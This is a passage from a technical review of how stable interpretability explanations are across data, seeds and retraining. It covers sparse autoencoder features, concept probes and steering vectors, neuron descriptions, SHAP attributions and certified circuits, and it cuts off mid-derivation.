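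The reference points may themselves make the features unstable when the training data change. They come from the training activations, so a new sample of text would move them, and the features with them. Keeping the old reference points would make the new dictionary more similar to the old one, but partly by ignoring the new data.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a penalty on large weights to the loss:

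λ(‖*W*enc‖² + ‖*W*dec‖²)

Each decoder direction in these SAEs has a fixed length of 1, so the penalty in practice affects only the encoder. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of strictly matched features across three seeds from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But these percentages count only live features, and the penalty killed about 90 percent of the dictionary. In one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 features survived. Thirty-five percent of 1,699 is about 600, and 2 percent of 16,384 is about 330. The number of reproducible features therefore roughly doubled, a much smaller gain than the increase in percentages.

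The paper suggests that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller dictionaries overlap more supports this explanation, and training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features would test it. The paper also reports that steering with a single feature succeeded in 13.0 percent of attempts with the penalty and 6.3 percent without it. These rates include only features that received a valid description. All 300 sampled features received one without the penalty, but only 185 of 300 did with it. If the other 115 counted as failures, the success rate with the penalty would be 8.0 percent, too close to 6.3 percent to establish a difference.

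Aligned training reduces the freedom of the SAE without shrinking its dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, start from the observation that each feature has two directions, one in the encoder that detects it and one in the decoder that writes it. Suppose that a single feature has to reconstruct an activation *x* perfectly:

*x* = (*w*enc · *x*) *w*dec

Then *x* must be a multiple of *w*dec, and substituting this into the equation gives *w*enc · *w*dec = 1. In ordinary SAEs, many features come close to this value but a substantial fraction have a product near zero, and those features tend to be hard to interpret. Aligned training forces the product to be 1 for every feature. It trains a free vector *z* and computes the encoder direction from it:

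*w*enc = *z* + *w*dec (1 − *z* · *w*dec) / ‖*w*dec‖²

For example, if *w*dec is (1, 0) and *z* is (0.3, 0.8), the product is 0.3. The formula adds 0.7 times *w*dec, which gives an encoder direction of (1, 0.8) and a product of 1.

In ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 features, aligned training reduced the share of features that are never active from roughly 20 percent to almost none. In Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 features, aligned SAEs trained from different seeds had more similar dictionaries than ordinary SAEs did throughout training. Brzozowski and Chung plot this difference but don't give a number for it, so it is hard to compare with the effects of the other remedies. Unlike the weight penalty, aligned training keeps nearly all features alive, so a smaller dictionary cannot explain the greater similarity.

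The constraint ties each encoder direction to its decoder direction, but the two can still rotate together. It therefore removes only part of the freedom that lets different seeds reach different but equally valid dictionaries, although Brzozowski and Chung argue that it removes this freedom. In the plane above, an SAE can satisfy the constraint with features at 0°, 120° and 240° or at 60°, 180° and 300° by using the same direction for the encoder and the decoder. Aligned training can therefore help with badly formed features, but it does not favor one well-formed set over another that describes the same plane.

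## Concept directions and neuron descriptions on different datasets

Sparse autoencoders learn their directions from unlabelled activations. Researchers who have a concept in mind, such as truthfulness or stripes, usually collect examples with and without it and compute one direction that separates the two groups. That direction depends on the examples they chose. A neuron's description also depends on the choice of texts if it is based on the ones that activate the neuron most.

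### Fitting a direction and estimating its error

A linear probe is a simple classifier that gives each activation *x* the score *w* · *x* + *b* and predicts the concept when the score is high. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to fit the labels, and *w* becomes the concept's direction. The difference-of-means method needs no training:

*v* = mean(examples with the concept) − mean(examples without it)

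Along each dimension, as with edge scores, averaging over *n* independent examples divides the variance by *n*. Subtracting one average from another adds their variances, and summing over all dimensions gives

expected squared error of *v* = *V*₁/*n*₁ + *V*₀/*n*₀

where *V*₁ and *V*₀ are the total variances of the two groups and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are their sizes. The error therefore grows with the spread of the examples and shrinks with their number.

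How far this error turns the direction depends on the length of the true difference δ. Two vectors from independent samples have a cosine of roughly

‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + squared error)

For example, if the squared error is 2‖δ‖²/*n*, the cosine is 0.71 for 5 examples, 0.94 for 30 and 0.99 for 200. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, saw a similar pattern in Llama 2. Their vectors varied widely with 5 to 30 examples, but had cosines above 0.99 with 200 to 500.

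Examples of a concept are often scarce, while examples without it are easy to collect. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, therefore kept the concept examples fixed and drew *N* random negative examples. For the difference of means, only *V*₀/*N* remains. They proved that the variance of logistic-regression probes also falls in proportion to 1/*N*, under conditions that they expect to hold in practice. They then varied *N* from 10 to 300 and fitted the curve *a*/*N* + *b* to the measured variance. For one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, the fitted curves give:

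| Method | *a* | *b* | Variance at *N* = 10 | Variance at *N* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24 | 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71 | 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Linear support vector machine | 3.01 | 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

When *N* grows thirtyfold, the variance of the support vector machine, another linear classifier, stays above 60 percent of its original value, although Wenkmann and Garreau call the 1/*N* decline universal. Randomness in the classifier's training may explain part of the remaining variance.

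Adding negative examples also cannot make up for having too few concept examples. A widely used image collection has about 50 examples per concept on average. If both groups have the same variance *V*, 50 concept examples and 1,000 negatives give a squared error of 0.021*V*, and unlimited negatives would only reduce it to 0.020*V*.

### A stable direction with an unstable score

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that Been Kim and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses such a direction to check whether a concept like stripes influences a prediction like "zebra". For each zebra image, the researcher computes how fast the zebra score rises as the activation moves along the concept direction. The TCAV score is the share of images for which this rate is positive, so a score of 0.5 means no consistent influence.

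Because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, it can remain unstable after the direction has become stable. Suppose 60 of 100 images have a clearly positive sensitivity, and the other 40 have a true sensitivity of zero and nearly identical gradients. A tiny error in the direction makes all 40 positive or all 40 negative, so the score is 1.0 with one sample of negative examples and 0.6 with another. A larger sample shrinks the error, but its sign is still random. Few real sensitivities are exactly zero, but the signs of those close to zero, like the ranking of nearly tied edges, become stable only with very large samples.

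In many of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the TCAV score fell and then levelled off. Their fitted curves imply a remaining standard deviation of about 0.04 for the ResNet-50 layer above and 0.15 for one layer of a text classifier based on BERT, an early language model. They recommend averaging the scores from several smaller samples.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, instead replace each yes-or-no vote with a smooth one:

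vote = Φ(α × sensitivity)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply it rises. In the example, each borderline image now counts as about one half, so the score is about 0.8 for every large sample. Schnoor and colleagues argue that, with this score, one direction fitted on all the examples is better than several fitted on parts of them. Assuming normally distributed scores, they derive a value of α that gives the same mean as the averaged method and no larger variance. Neither remedy helps if the examples are unrepresentative.

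### The same concept in another dataset

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, fitted two directions for each of 32 concepts in one image classifier, one from each of two collections of labelled images. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine of only 0.078. Yet concepts could be classified well using these directions, with an average AUROC above 0.85. (AUROC is the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing.) The collections differ greatly. For example, dogs appear in 12 percent of the images in one and 0.5 percent in the other.

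A low cosine does not prove that two probes detect different things, because it gives equal weight to dimensions in which the activations barely vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weight the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

weighted cosine = *w*ᵀΣ*u* / √(*w*ᵀΣ*w* × *u*ᵀΣ*u*)

This is the correlation between the scores that probes *w* and *u* give to the same test data. Two made-up pairs of probes in two independent dimensions show how far it can differ from the ordinary cosine:

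| Probes | Ordinary cosine | Standard deviation in each dimension | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | −0.80 | 10 and 0.1 | 0.998 |
| (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) | 0.98 | 1 and 50 | −0.92 |

The two members of the first pair rank the data almost identically, even though they look opposed. In the second pair, the two look almost identical, but their rankings are nearly reversed.

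Ying and colleagues trained probes to separate true from false statements in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes for definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics worked well on one another's datasets. They did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, and on statements made after an instruction to be dishonest. The weighted cosine between probes accounted for 98 percent of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports the same advantage for the weighted cosine across eight combinations of models, layers and concepts.

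This close fit follows partly from the setup. One of the two probes was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so any probe whose scores correlate with its scores must also do well. Computing the weighted cosine also requires labelled examples from the new domain, so it is more useful for explaining a failed transfer than for predicting one.

### Whether a question can be answered

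Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, compared probes with SAE features on answerability, which is whether the model has enough information to answer a question. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions, to train probes on Gemma 2 and to search a ready-made SAE for single features that predict answerability. On other SQuAD examples, the best features were about 80 percent accurate and the probes about 90 percent. Transfer to four other datasets was uneven:

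| Dataset | What the model has to judge | Result at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| IDK | Questions in the style of SQuAD | A few features match the probe |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | Features do badly |
| Equations | Whether all the needed values are given | Several features and the probe do well |
| Celebrities | The age of a real actor or an invented person | Some features do fairly well, the probe badly |

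Heindrich and colleagues also searched each dataset separately and found single features with over 80 percent accuracy on each, but these were often not the features that the SQuAD search had selected. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. The failure is therefore at least partly due to the search rather than the SAE, although an SAE trained on other text might have different features.

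Ten probes trained on different random samples of SQuAD also differed strongly in their accuracy on the other datasets, even though their directions were very similar. The second pair of made-up probes above shows how this can happen. SQuAD may barely constrain a dimension that varies widely in another dataset, so a small difference between probes in that dimension can have a large effect on accuracy there. Rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways hardly affected either method, so a researcher who tested only new wordings would have concluded that the probes were robust.

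### Descriptions of a fixed neuron

When researchers describe an existing neuron, its direction stays the same and only the description can change. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated each neuron in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a Wikipedia-based dataset described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking out documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

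Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82 percent of the sentence sets for random directions, 80 percent of those for neurons and 14 percent of randomly drawn sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to annotators being quick to see patterns, but mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the extreme sentences in any direction tend to come from one cluster and share a topic. Each text collection occupies its own region, so the extreme sentences in a different collection usually come from a different cluster.

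Some directions did have a consistent meaning. For 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs in each collection, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased. Only about 1.6 percent of pairs had the same trend in all four collections, but this is still far more than chance would produce.

Later work found the same dependence with other methods. Ramaswamy and colleagues automatically labelled 123 neurons in their image classifier, and the two image collections gave 60 of them very different labels. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. For language models, *FADE* (2025) notes that descriptions based only on the strongest activations tend to be concise but incomplete, while examples sampled from a wider range cover more of what activates a feature. *Circuit Insights* (2025) found that descriptions depended on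 the text searched, and that searching 2.3 billion tokens gave better results than searching 24 million. Adding information from the model's weights, which do not depend on the text searched, reduced this dependence.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed how large a probing dataset must be. They assume that a method chooses, from a list of *C* concepts, the one most similar to the neuron's activity on *n* inputs. If similarity is the share of inputs on which neuron and concept agree, then with probability 1 − *p* every estimate is within

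*r* = √(ln(2*C*/*p*) / (2*n*))

of its true value, and the chosen concept is at most 2*r* worse than the best one. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and *p* = 0.05, 2*r* is 0.046.

This guarantee is of little use for rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on 5 percent of inputs and a concept occurs on 0.1 percent. The two agree on 95.1 percent of inputs if the neuron is active every time the concept occurs, and on 94.9 percent if it never is. The guarantee is far too coarse to distinguish these cases. AUROC would separate them clearly, but its error bound for such a concept is about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too large to be useful.

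Yan and colleagues also propose running the labelling method on 100 bootstrap samples and reporting a set of labels that together account for at least 95 of the runs. A set is less misleading than a single label when several labels fit about equally well. But all 100 samples come from the same probing dataset, so the set would probably not show that a neuron labelled "horse" on that dataset is labelled "pool table" on another.

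### Averages that hide opposite effects

Researchers call a concept direction a steering vector when they use it to steer a model. Braun and colleagues computed steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat by averaging the difference between activations for answers that show the behaviour and those for answers that do not. They measured each vector's effect on a prompt as the change in the logit difference between the two answers.

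Steering had a positive effect on average, but it moved about a third of prompts the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 percent depending on the behaviour. For example, if steering adds 1.5 to the logit difference on two thirds of prompts and subtracts 0.6 on the rest, the average gain is 0.8. Doubling the effect on every prompt would double this average while making a third of the prompts worse, which reporting the share of prompts that move the wrong way would reveal.

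More training data would not remove these reversals, because the vectors came from 250 examples, enough for a new sample to give almost the same vector. Each steering vector was an accurate average of activation differences that did not all point the same way. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better for behaviours whose individual activation differences pointed in more similar directions. Braun's later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent many behaviours.

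The format of the training prompts changed the vectors far more than resampling did. Across seven formats, vectors trained on the same examples had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but their average effects were similar. Vectors that point in different directions can share a useful component. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1).

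Some reversals come from irrelevant features of the prompt. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that the effect of steering often depended on whether the desired answer was option A or option B, and that the option that was easier to steer toward differed between datasets. Researchers can check for this by reporting the effect separately for each option. But if they try many such splits until one accounts for the variation, the result may be a coincidence.

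A direction can also detect a concept reliably but steer the model the wrong way. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identifies this in 15 combinations of model and concept. Good classification on new data is therefore not enough to show what adding a direction to the model will do.

### A direction that moved, or a label that was too broad

When an explanation fails on new data, the model may represent the concept along a different direction there, or the original direction may never have stood for the whole concept. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) gives a simple case of a direction that moves. A network sees red and blue shapes, and the direction from circles to squares may differ between the colours. If a researcher fits a probe of length 1 to the red shapes, the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle along that probe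 is

‖*u*(blue)‖ × cos(*u*(red), *u*(blue))

where *u* is the difference between the two averages for one colour. A cosine of 1 gives full transfer, 0 gives none, and a negative value reverses the labels. The red probe was correct for red shapes, and the direction for shape really is different for blue ones.

By contrast, the direction of BERT's neuron 221 is fixed by definition, so the problem was the description. "Song titles" was too broad because the neuron also responds to other things.

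Evidence is mixed on whether truth probes find the same direction across tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) argues that each task has its own truth direction, because most pairs of probes had cosine similarities below 0.5 and less similar probes transferred less well. Ying and colleagues reply that a probe trained on all their domains together did about as well as each domain's own probe. They argue that general truth directions exist but that training on a single domain fails to isolate them.

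However, a joint probe can succeed even if the model has no single shared direction. If truth lies along (1, 0) in one domain and (0, 1) in another, a probe along (1, 1) can work in both, provided that the other dimension varies little in each. A stricter test is to train the joint probe without one domain and then test it on that domain. Steering with domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering with the general direction slightly reduced performance. A probe may therefore find a general direction in the activations that the model does not use.

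Researchers can test whether a direction's description is too broad by changing something that should not matter if the description is right. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) kept the task the same but changed which answer label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new mapping, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old label. The direction was therefore partly tied to a particular answer label, so "correct answer" would have been too broad a description. The paper also compared the task's own direction with others of the same length. In Llama, the task's direction had an effect of 0.824 and the others at most 0.085. In Qwen, it had an effect of 0.544, while three comparison directions reached 0.612 to 0.665, so its effect there was poor evidence that it represented the task.

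## Retraining the model on changed data

When two circuits found in the same model differ, the cause may be noise, an incomplete circuit or a difference between the prompts. Retraining produces a new model, so the circuits found before and after it can differ even when each is complete and correct for its own model.

### Separating data, seed and search

Retraining usually changes more than the data. Training starts from random weights, and a new seed alone can change what a model learns, as it does for sparse autoencoders. The search for an explanation then adds noise of its own. Isolating the effect of the training data takes three comparisons:

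1. repeated explanations of one fixed model, each on a new sample of probing data;
2. explanations of models with the same training data but different seeds;
3. explanations of models with resampled training data and different seeds.

Each comparison contains the variation in the one before it. If the sources are independent, their variances add up:

total variance = search noise + effect of the seed + effect of the training data

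Suppose that one importance score has the following made-up standard deviations:

| Comparison | Standard deviation | Variance | Newly added variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed model | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 (search) |
| Same data, new seeds | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0016 (seed) |
| Resampled data, new seeds | 0.06 | 0.0036 | 0.0011 (data) |

The training data account for 31 percent of the total variance here. A researcher who skipped the second comparison would attribute 75 percent of it to the training data.

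No published study appears to have made all three comparisons with one model and one explanation method, so the evidence comes from separate studies. For fixed models, the overlap between circuits depends heavily on the search used to find them. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.56 between bootstrap circuits, whereas *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 0.8 to 1.0 across three searches, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports 0.973 for a method designed to be stable.

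Circuits are also hard to compare across retrained models because the order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 3 in one model need not correspond to head 3 in a model trained from another seed, so two models could work the same way and still share almost no edges when the edges are matched by name. Input attributions (scores for how much each input contributed to a prediction) are easier to compare because inputs keep the same names across models.

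### Input attributions under bootstrap retraining

SHAP, a popular attribution method, scores each input by the change in the model's prediction when that input is added to a group of the others, averaged over all possible groups. The scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction for a given case and its average prediction.

In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied SHAP to models that distinguish two types of leukaemia from 7,129 gene measurements. Models from three train–test splits all classified their test samples perfectly, but the three highest-scoring genes differed from split to split. The dataset has only 72 samples, so a perfect test score is weak evidence that the models are equally good. A new split also changes which samples SHAP explains, so retraining may not account for all of the difference.

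Their remedy is to retrain on many bootstrap samples and combine the results into one score for each input:

RoSHAP = (1 − *P*₀) × *m*² / *s*

For each retrained model, RoSHAP adds up an input's absolute SHAP values over the samples explained. *P*₀ is the share of models in which this total is zero, *m* is the median of the nonzero totals, and *s* is the standard deviation of the totals. In a simulation with 10 real signals among 1,000 inputs, a single SHAP analysis gave the strongest signal a score of zero and ranked it 669th. RoSHAP ranked it first after 1,000 retrainings and second after 10.

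An input that scores well on RoSHAP is one that most retrained models use, which is not always one that any particular model needs most. Suppose that genes G1 and G2 carry the same information and each model picks one of them at random, while every model makes some use of G3:

| Gene | Total in each model | 1 − *P*₀ | *m* | *s* | RoSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 10 in half the models, 0 in the others | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
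| G2 | 0 where G1 has 10, and 10 elsewhere | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| G3 | About 6 in every model | 1 | 6 | 1 | 36 |

RoSHAP ranks G3 first, although every model relies more on G1 or G2. Rankings can vary this widely in practice. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) describes an ensemble of models for the Framingham heart data, each trained on its own bootstrap sample. One model ranked the two blood-pressure measurements first and second, while others ranked them near the bottom.

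Xiang and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, an image classifier, on 50 bootstrap samples of the CIFAR-10 image collection. Most of the 50 models recognised one picture of a ship, but the highest-scoring patch lay on the water in one run and on the ship in another. The map combined across all 50 models highlights the ship, even though the first of these two models relied heavily on the water. The researchers present the maps as examples and don't report how often the important patches move. The maps also cannot show how much a new random seed alone would have moved those patches.

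### Estimating the variation without retraining

Retraining a model 50 times is expensive. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, estimate the uncertainty from a single decision tree or forest instead. A tree sorts cases into leaves, and each leaf predicts the share of its training cases that belong to the target class. The method keeps the tree's structure and imagines a few extra cases with unknown labels. If a leaf has *n* target cases out of *N* and receives *m* extra ones, its prediction can lie anywhere from

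*n* / (*N* + *m*) to (*n* + *m*) / (*N* + *m*)

If a leaf contains 60 cases and 20 are target cases, one extra case turns its prediction of 0.333 into a range from 0.328 to 0.344. For a fixed tree structure, every SHAP value is a weighted sum of leaf predictions, so the leaf ranges give a range for each SHAP value. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, two extra cases gave SHAP ranges of 0.133 to 0.141 for glucose and 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index. These ranges overlap, so the order of the two inputs is uncertain, but both ranges are well above those of all other inputs.

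Zhu and colleagues checked the method by retraining on 100 bootstrap samples and recording how far each SHAP value moved. Across four datasets, the rank correlation between the predicted and observed spread was 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees and 0.80 to 0.92 for forests. The method assumes that retraining does not change a tree's structure, but a single tree can end up with entirely different splits. The correlation may be higher for forests because they average over many structures.

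The correlations show that the method can roughly rank inputs by how much they vary, but not that the ranges are wide enough to contain the values from retrained models. Part of the agreement may also be trivial, because an input the model barely uses will have a narrow range under both approaches.

### New seeds and new test images

A common shortcut is to keep one trained model and resample the test cases. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, show how much uncertainty this can miss. They trained five networks on the same data to predict where a person in a photograph is looking. The networks differed only in their random start.

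The study compared two versions of a heatmap method that marks the pixels behind a prediction. For each version, the researchers deleted the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the predicted gaze direction moved, since a good heatmap should find pixels that the prediction depends on. The table gives the new version's advantage and two 95 percent margins of error. The margins for new seeds come from the published standard deviations across the five networks.

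| Pixels deleted | Advantage of new version | Margin from resampling 2,996 images | Margin from five seeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.97° | ±0.095° | ±0.58° | 6 |
| 40% | 1.72° | ±0.135° | ±0.72° | 5 |
| 70% | 0.06° | ±0.075° | ±1.03° | 14 |
| 90% | −0.35° | ±0.035° | ±1.09° | about 30 |

With 90 percent of the pixels deleted, the older version looks reliably better when the images are resampled. But results vary so much between seeds that the five networks are not enough to tell which version is better.

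The sixfold ratio at 10 percent depends on having thousands of images and only five networks. With 20 networks and the same spread, the margin from seeds would shrink to about ±0.22°, roughly twice the margin from images. The ratio also concerns the gap between two methods' scores, so it does not measure how similar the heatmaps themselves are. Bin Zaqy and Bent never resampled the training data, so the ratio leaves out any variation that new data would add.

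### Whether the same algorithm returns

By 2020, researchers had found that many image models detect curves with similar circuits. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested how far such recurrence goes in very small networks that learn group composition, a family of tasks that includes addition on a clock face. They concluded that the networks all use one algorithm, which turns each input into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and reads the answer off the product. On a clock with *n* hours the matrices are rotations, and for the sum *a* + *b* each candidate answer *c* gets the score

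score(*c*) = cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / *n*)

The frequency *k* is a whole number that the network settles on during training. On a five-hour clock, a network with *k* = 1 and a network with *k* = 2 would score the candidates like this:

| Candidate's distance past the right answer | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 hour | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| 2 hours | −0.81 | 0.31 |
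| 3 hours | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 4 hours | 0.31 | −0.81 |

Both networks always choose the right answer, although the correlation between their scores is exactly zero. Real networks combine several frequencies, or the equivalent for other groups. Chughtai and colleagues found that which ones a network learns, how many, and in what order all vary with the random seed. They call this weak universality, meaning that the general algorithm recurs but its details are arbitrary.

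In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia language models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept 80 percent of the model's performance. Individual attention heads gained and lost roles, sometimes late in training, but the algorithm for indirect object identification stayed the same and was similar across model sizes. Heads that copy the right name emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, regardless of model size.

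Successive checkpoints share most of their training, so this stability is weak evidence about a model retrained from scratch. Tigges and colleagues used only 70 prompts for indirect object identification, so some of the changes in the circuits they found may be sampling noise.

Later work compared separate training runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) searched nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes for heads that attend to the previous token. These heads emerged at about the same point in every run, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their location varied. In Pythia-14M they formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found the same pattern in Pythia-14M for heads that help resolve ambiguous words. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's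 predictions.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, ran a much larger seed experiment. They trained 50 copies of each of their smaller architectures and 5 of each version of GPT-2 small, changing only the seed. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of every other copy, then averaged these similarities. In one eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and their instability was greater in deeper models and on longer prompts. Changing the optimiser from Adam to AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, made heads in the deeper models more stable with almost no change in performance.

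Some of the dip in stability in the middle layers may come from the matching rule. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours in the same model, while those in middle layers are more distinct. When the heads in a layer are similar, almost any head will have a close match in another model, even if the two play different roles. The researchers also found that the residual stream is more stable than the heads, but this comparison calls for caution because they measured the two with different similarity scores.

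These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Tigges and colleagues asked whether the same kinds of heads work together in the same way, while Bali and colleagues asked whether individual heads have close counterparts. As with the clock networks, models can use the same algorithm even if their parts are very different.

### Removing part of the training data

Very few studies edit a language model's training data, retrain it and compare its internal mechanisms. The most direct is by Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They first estimated how much each training sample *z* had contributed to a particular head:

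influence(*z*) = −∇*L*(*z*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*f*

*L* is the model's loss on the sample, *f* measures how well the head does its job, and *H* describes the curvature of the loss. The gradients cover only the head's weights. The researchers then retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters through the period when induction heads form. They removed or duplicated up to 10 percent of the samples and kept the seed and data order unchanged.

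Removing the most influential samples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing as many random samples had almost no effect. The influential samples were often highly repetitive, such as XML code or strings of repeated characters. But the heads eventually reached similar strength with or without these samples, and they kept developing even when the researchers withheld 95 percent of the data for part of this period.

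The experiment does not show that deleting a random tenth of the data matters less than changing the seed. It tracked how strongly a head performs its function, and Trott found that the strength and timing of a similar kind of head also barely change between seeds. A test of the edges in a whole circuit might give a different answer. Induction heads are also useful on almost any text, whereas a mechanism that depends on a rare kind of document might never form if the training data lacked those documents.

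*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) extends the approach to fine-tuning. It estimates how each of 200 training examples changes a simple formula that predicts Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's refusals from SAE features. The formula summarises the model's behaviour and is not a circuit. No study yet seems to resample a language model's training data, repeat the circuit search on every retrained model and compare the results with a baseline in which only the random seed changes.

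### From one model to its successor

Training rewards a model only for its outputs, so a model can learn any mechanism that produces the right outputs on the training data. The leukaemia models had many informative genes they could use, and the clock networks had several frequencies. Equal accuracy on ordinary test data does not show that two models use the same ones. If genes G1 and G2 always rise together in the data, a model that reads G1 and a model that reads G2 will give the same output on every test case. Their outputs will differ for a patient in whom only one of the two genes is high, and an explanation of one model would then mislead a doctor who uses the other.

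Whether an explanation of one model applies to its successor therefore depends on the kind of claim it makes. Trott distinguishes claims about what a component does, when it forms in training, where it sits, how it connects to other components and what region of weight space it occupies. For simple, widely useful heads, there is good evidence that function and timing carry over to a model retrained with the same recipe. Position carries over only roughly, and a head's index number does not carry over. If developers continue training an existing model instead of starting again, its heads keep their index numbers, but Tigges and colleagues' results are a reason to check that they still have the same roles.

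Bali and colleagues warn that circuits which do not recur across seeds risk being "stochastic artifacts". The warning applies when researchers generalise beyond one model. In their example, a circuit from a model trained on medical data should not be taken to explain the disease unless it reappears in other training runs. The warning is too harsh when the aim is to explain a single model, because a circuit that arose by chance in training can still be what that model uses.

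How many runs are enough depends on the risk that a user can accept. If a mechanism appears in all *n* retrained models, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of such models that lack it is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For one model the limit is 95 percent, so explaining that model provides almost no evidence about the next training run. The limit falls to 28 percent with nine runs and 6 percent with 50. The calculation assumes that the next model is trained with the same recipe as the models already examined, which is not true if the developer changes the training data.

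## Methods that guarantee stability under edits to the data

Researchers can make explanations more stable by scoring edges more accurately, as Wu and colleagues do with CEAP, by selecting edges across bootstrap samples, by grouping prompts before the search, or by pooling features from several dictionaries. The evidence for these methods comes from experiments, so an untested change to the data could still alter the result. *Certified Circuits* instead offers a mathematical guarantee that covers every combination of edits up to a fixed number, where one edit adds, removes or replaces a single example.

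### Voting on random subsets

The method works with any algorithm that turns a dataset into a circuit:

1. Delete each example with probability *p*, independently of the others.
2. Run the algorithm on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and record each component's vote share, the proportion of runs that include it.
4. Certify a component "in" if more than a share *t* of the runs include it, certify it "out" if more than *t* exclude it, and otherwise abstain.

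The certified circuit consists of the components certified in. They can be neurons or edges, depending on the algorithm.

The vote share from 1,000 runs is only an estimate of the share over all possible deletions. The method uses one batch of runs to guess whether a component should be included or excluded, and a fresh batch to test that guess. The test becomes stricter as the number of components grows, which keeps the chance of any wrong certification below 0.1 percent. With 3,840 candidate components and a threshold of 0.95, a component needs about 98 percent of the 1,000 votes to be certified.

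### How many edits the vote can absorb

The guarantee comes from *RS-Del* (2023), which used random deletions to prove that a classifier's output cannot change when a few elements of a sequence are edited. Here the sequence is the dataset, and the output is whether a given component belongs to the circuit.

Take a dataset and a version of it with *r* edits, and delete examples from both with the same random choices wherever the two correspond. With probability *p*ʳ, the deletions remove every example involved in an edit. The two samples are then identical, and the algorithm returns the same circuit for both. The samples can differ only in the other 1 − *p*ʳ of cases. In the worst case, all of those votes go against the component, so

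new vote share ≥ old vote share − (1 − *p*ʳ)

The old share was above *t*. The new share is therefore certain to stay above one half if

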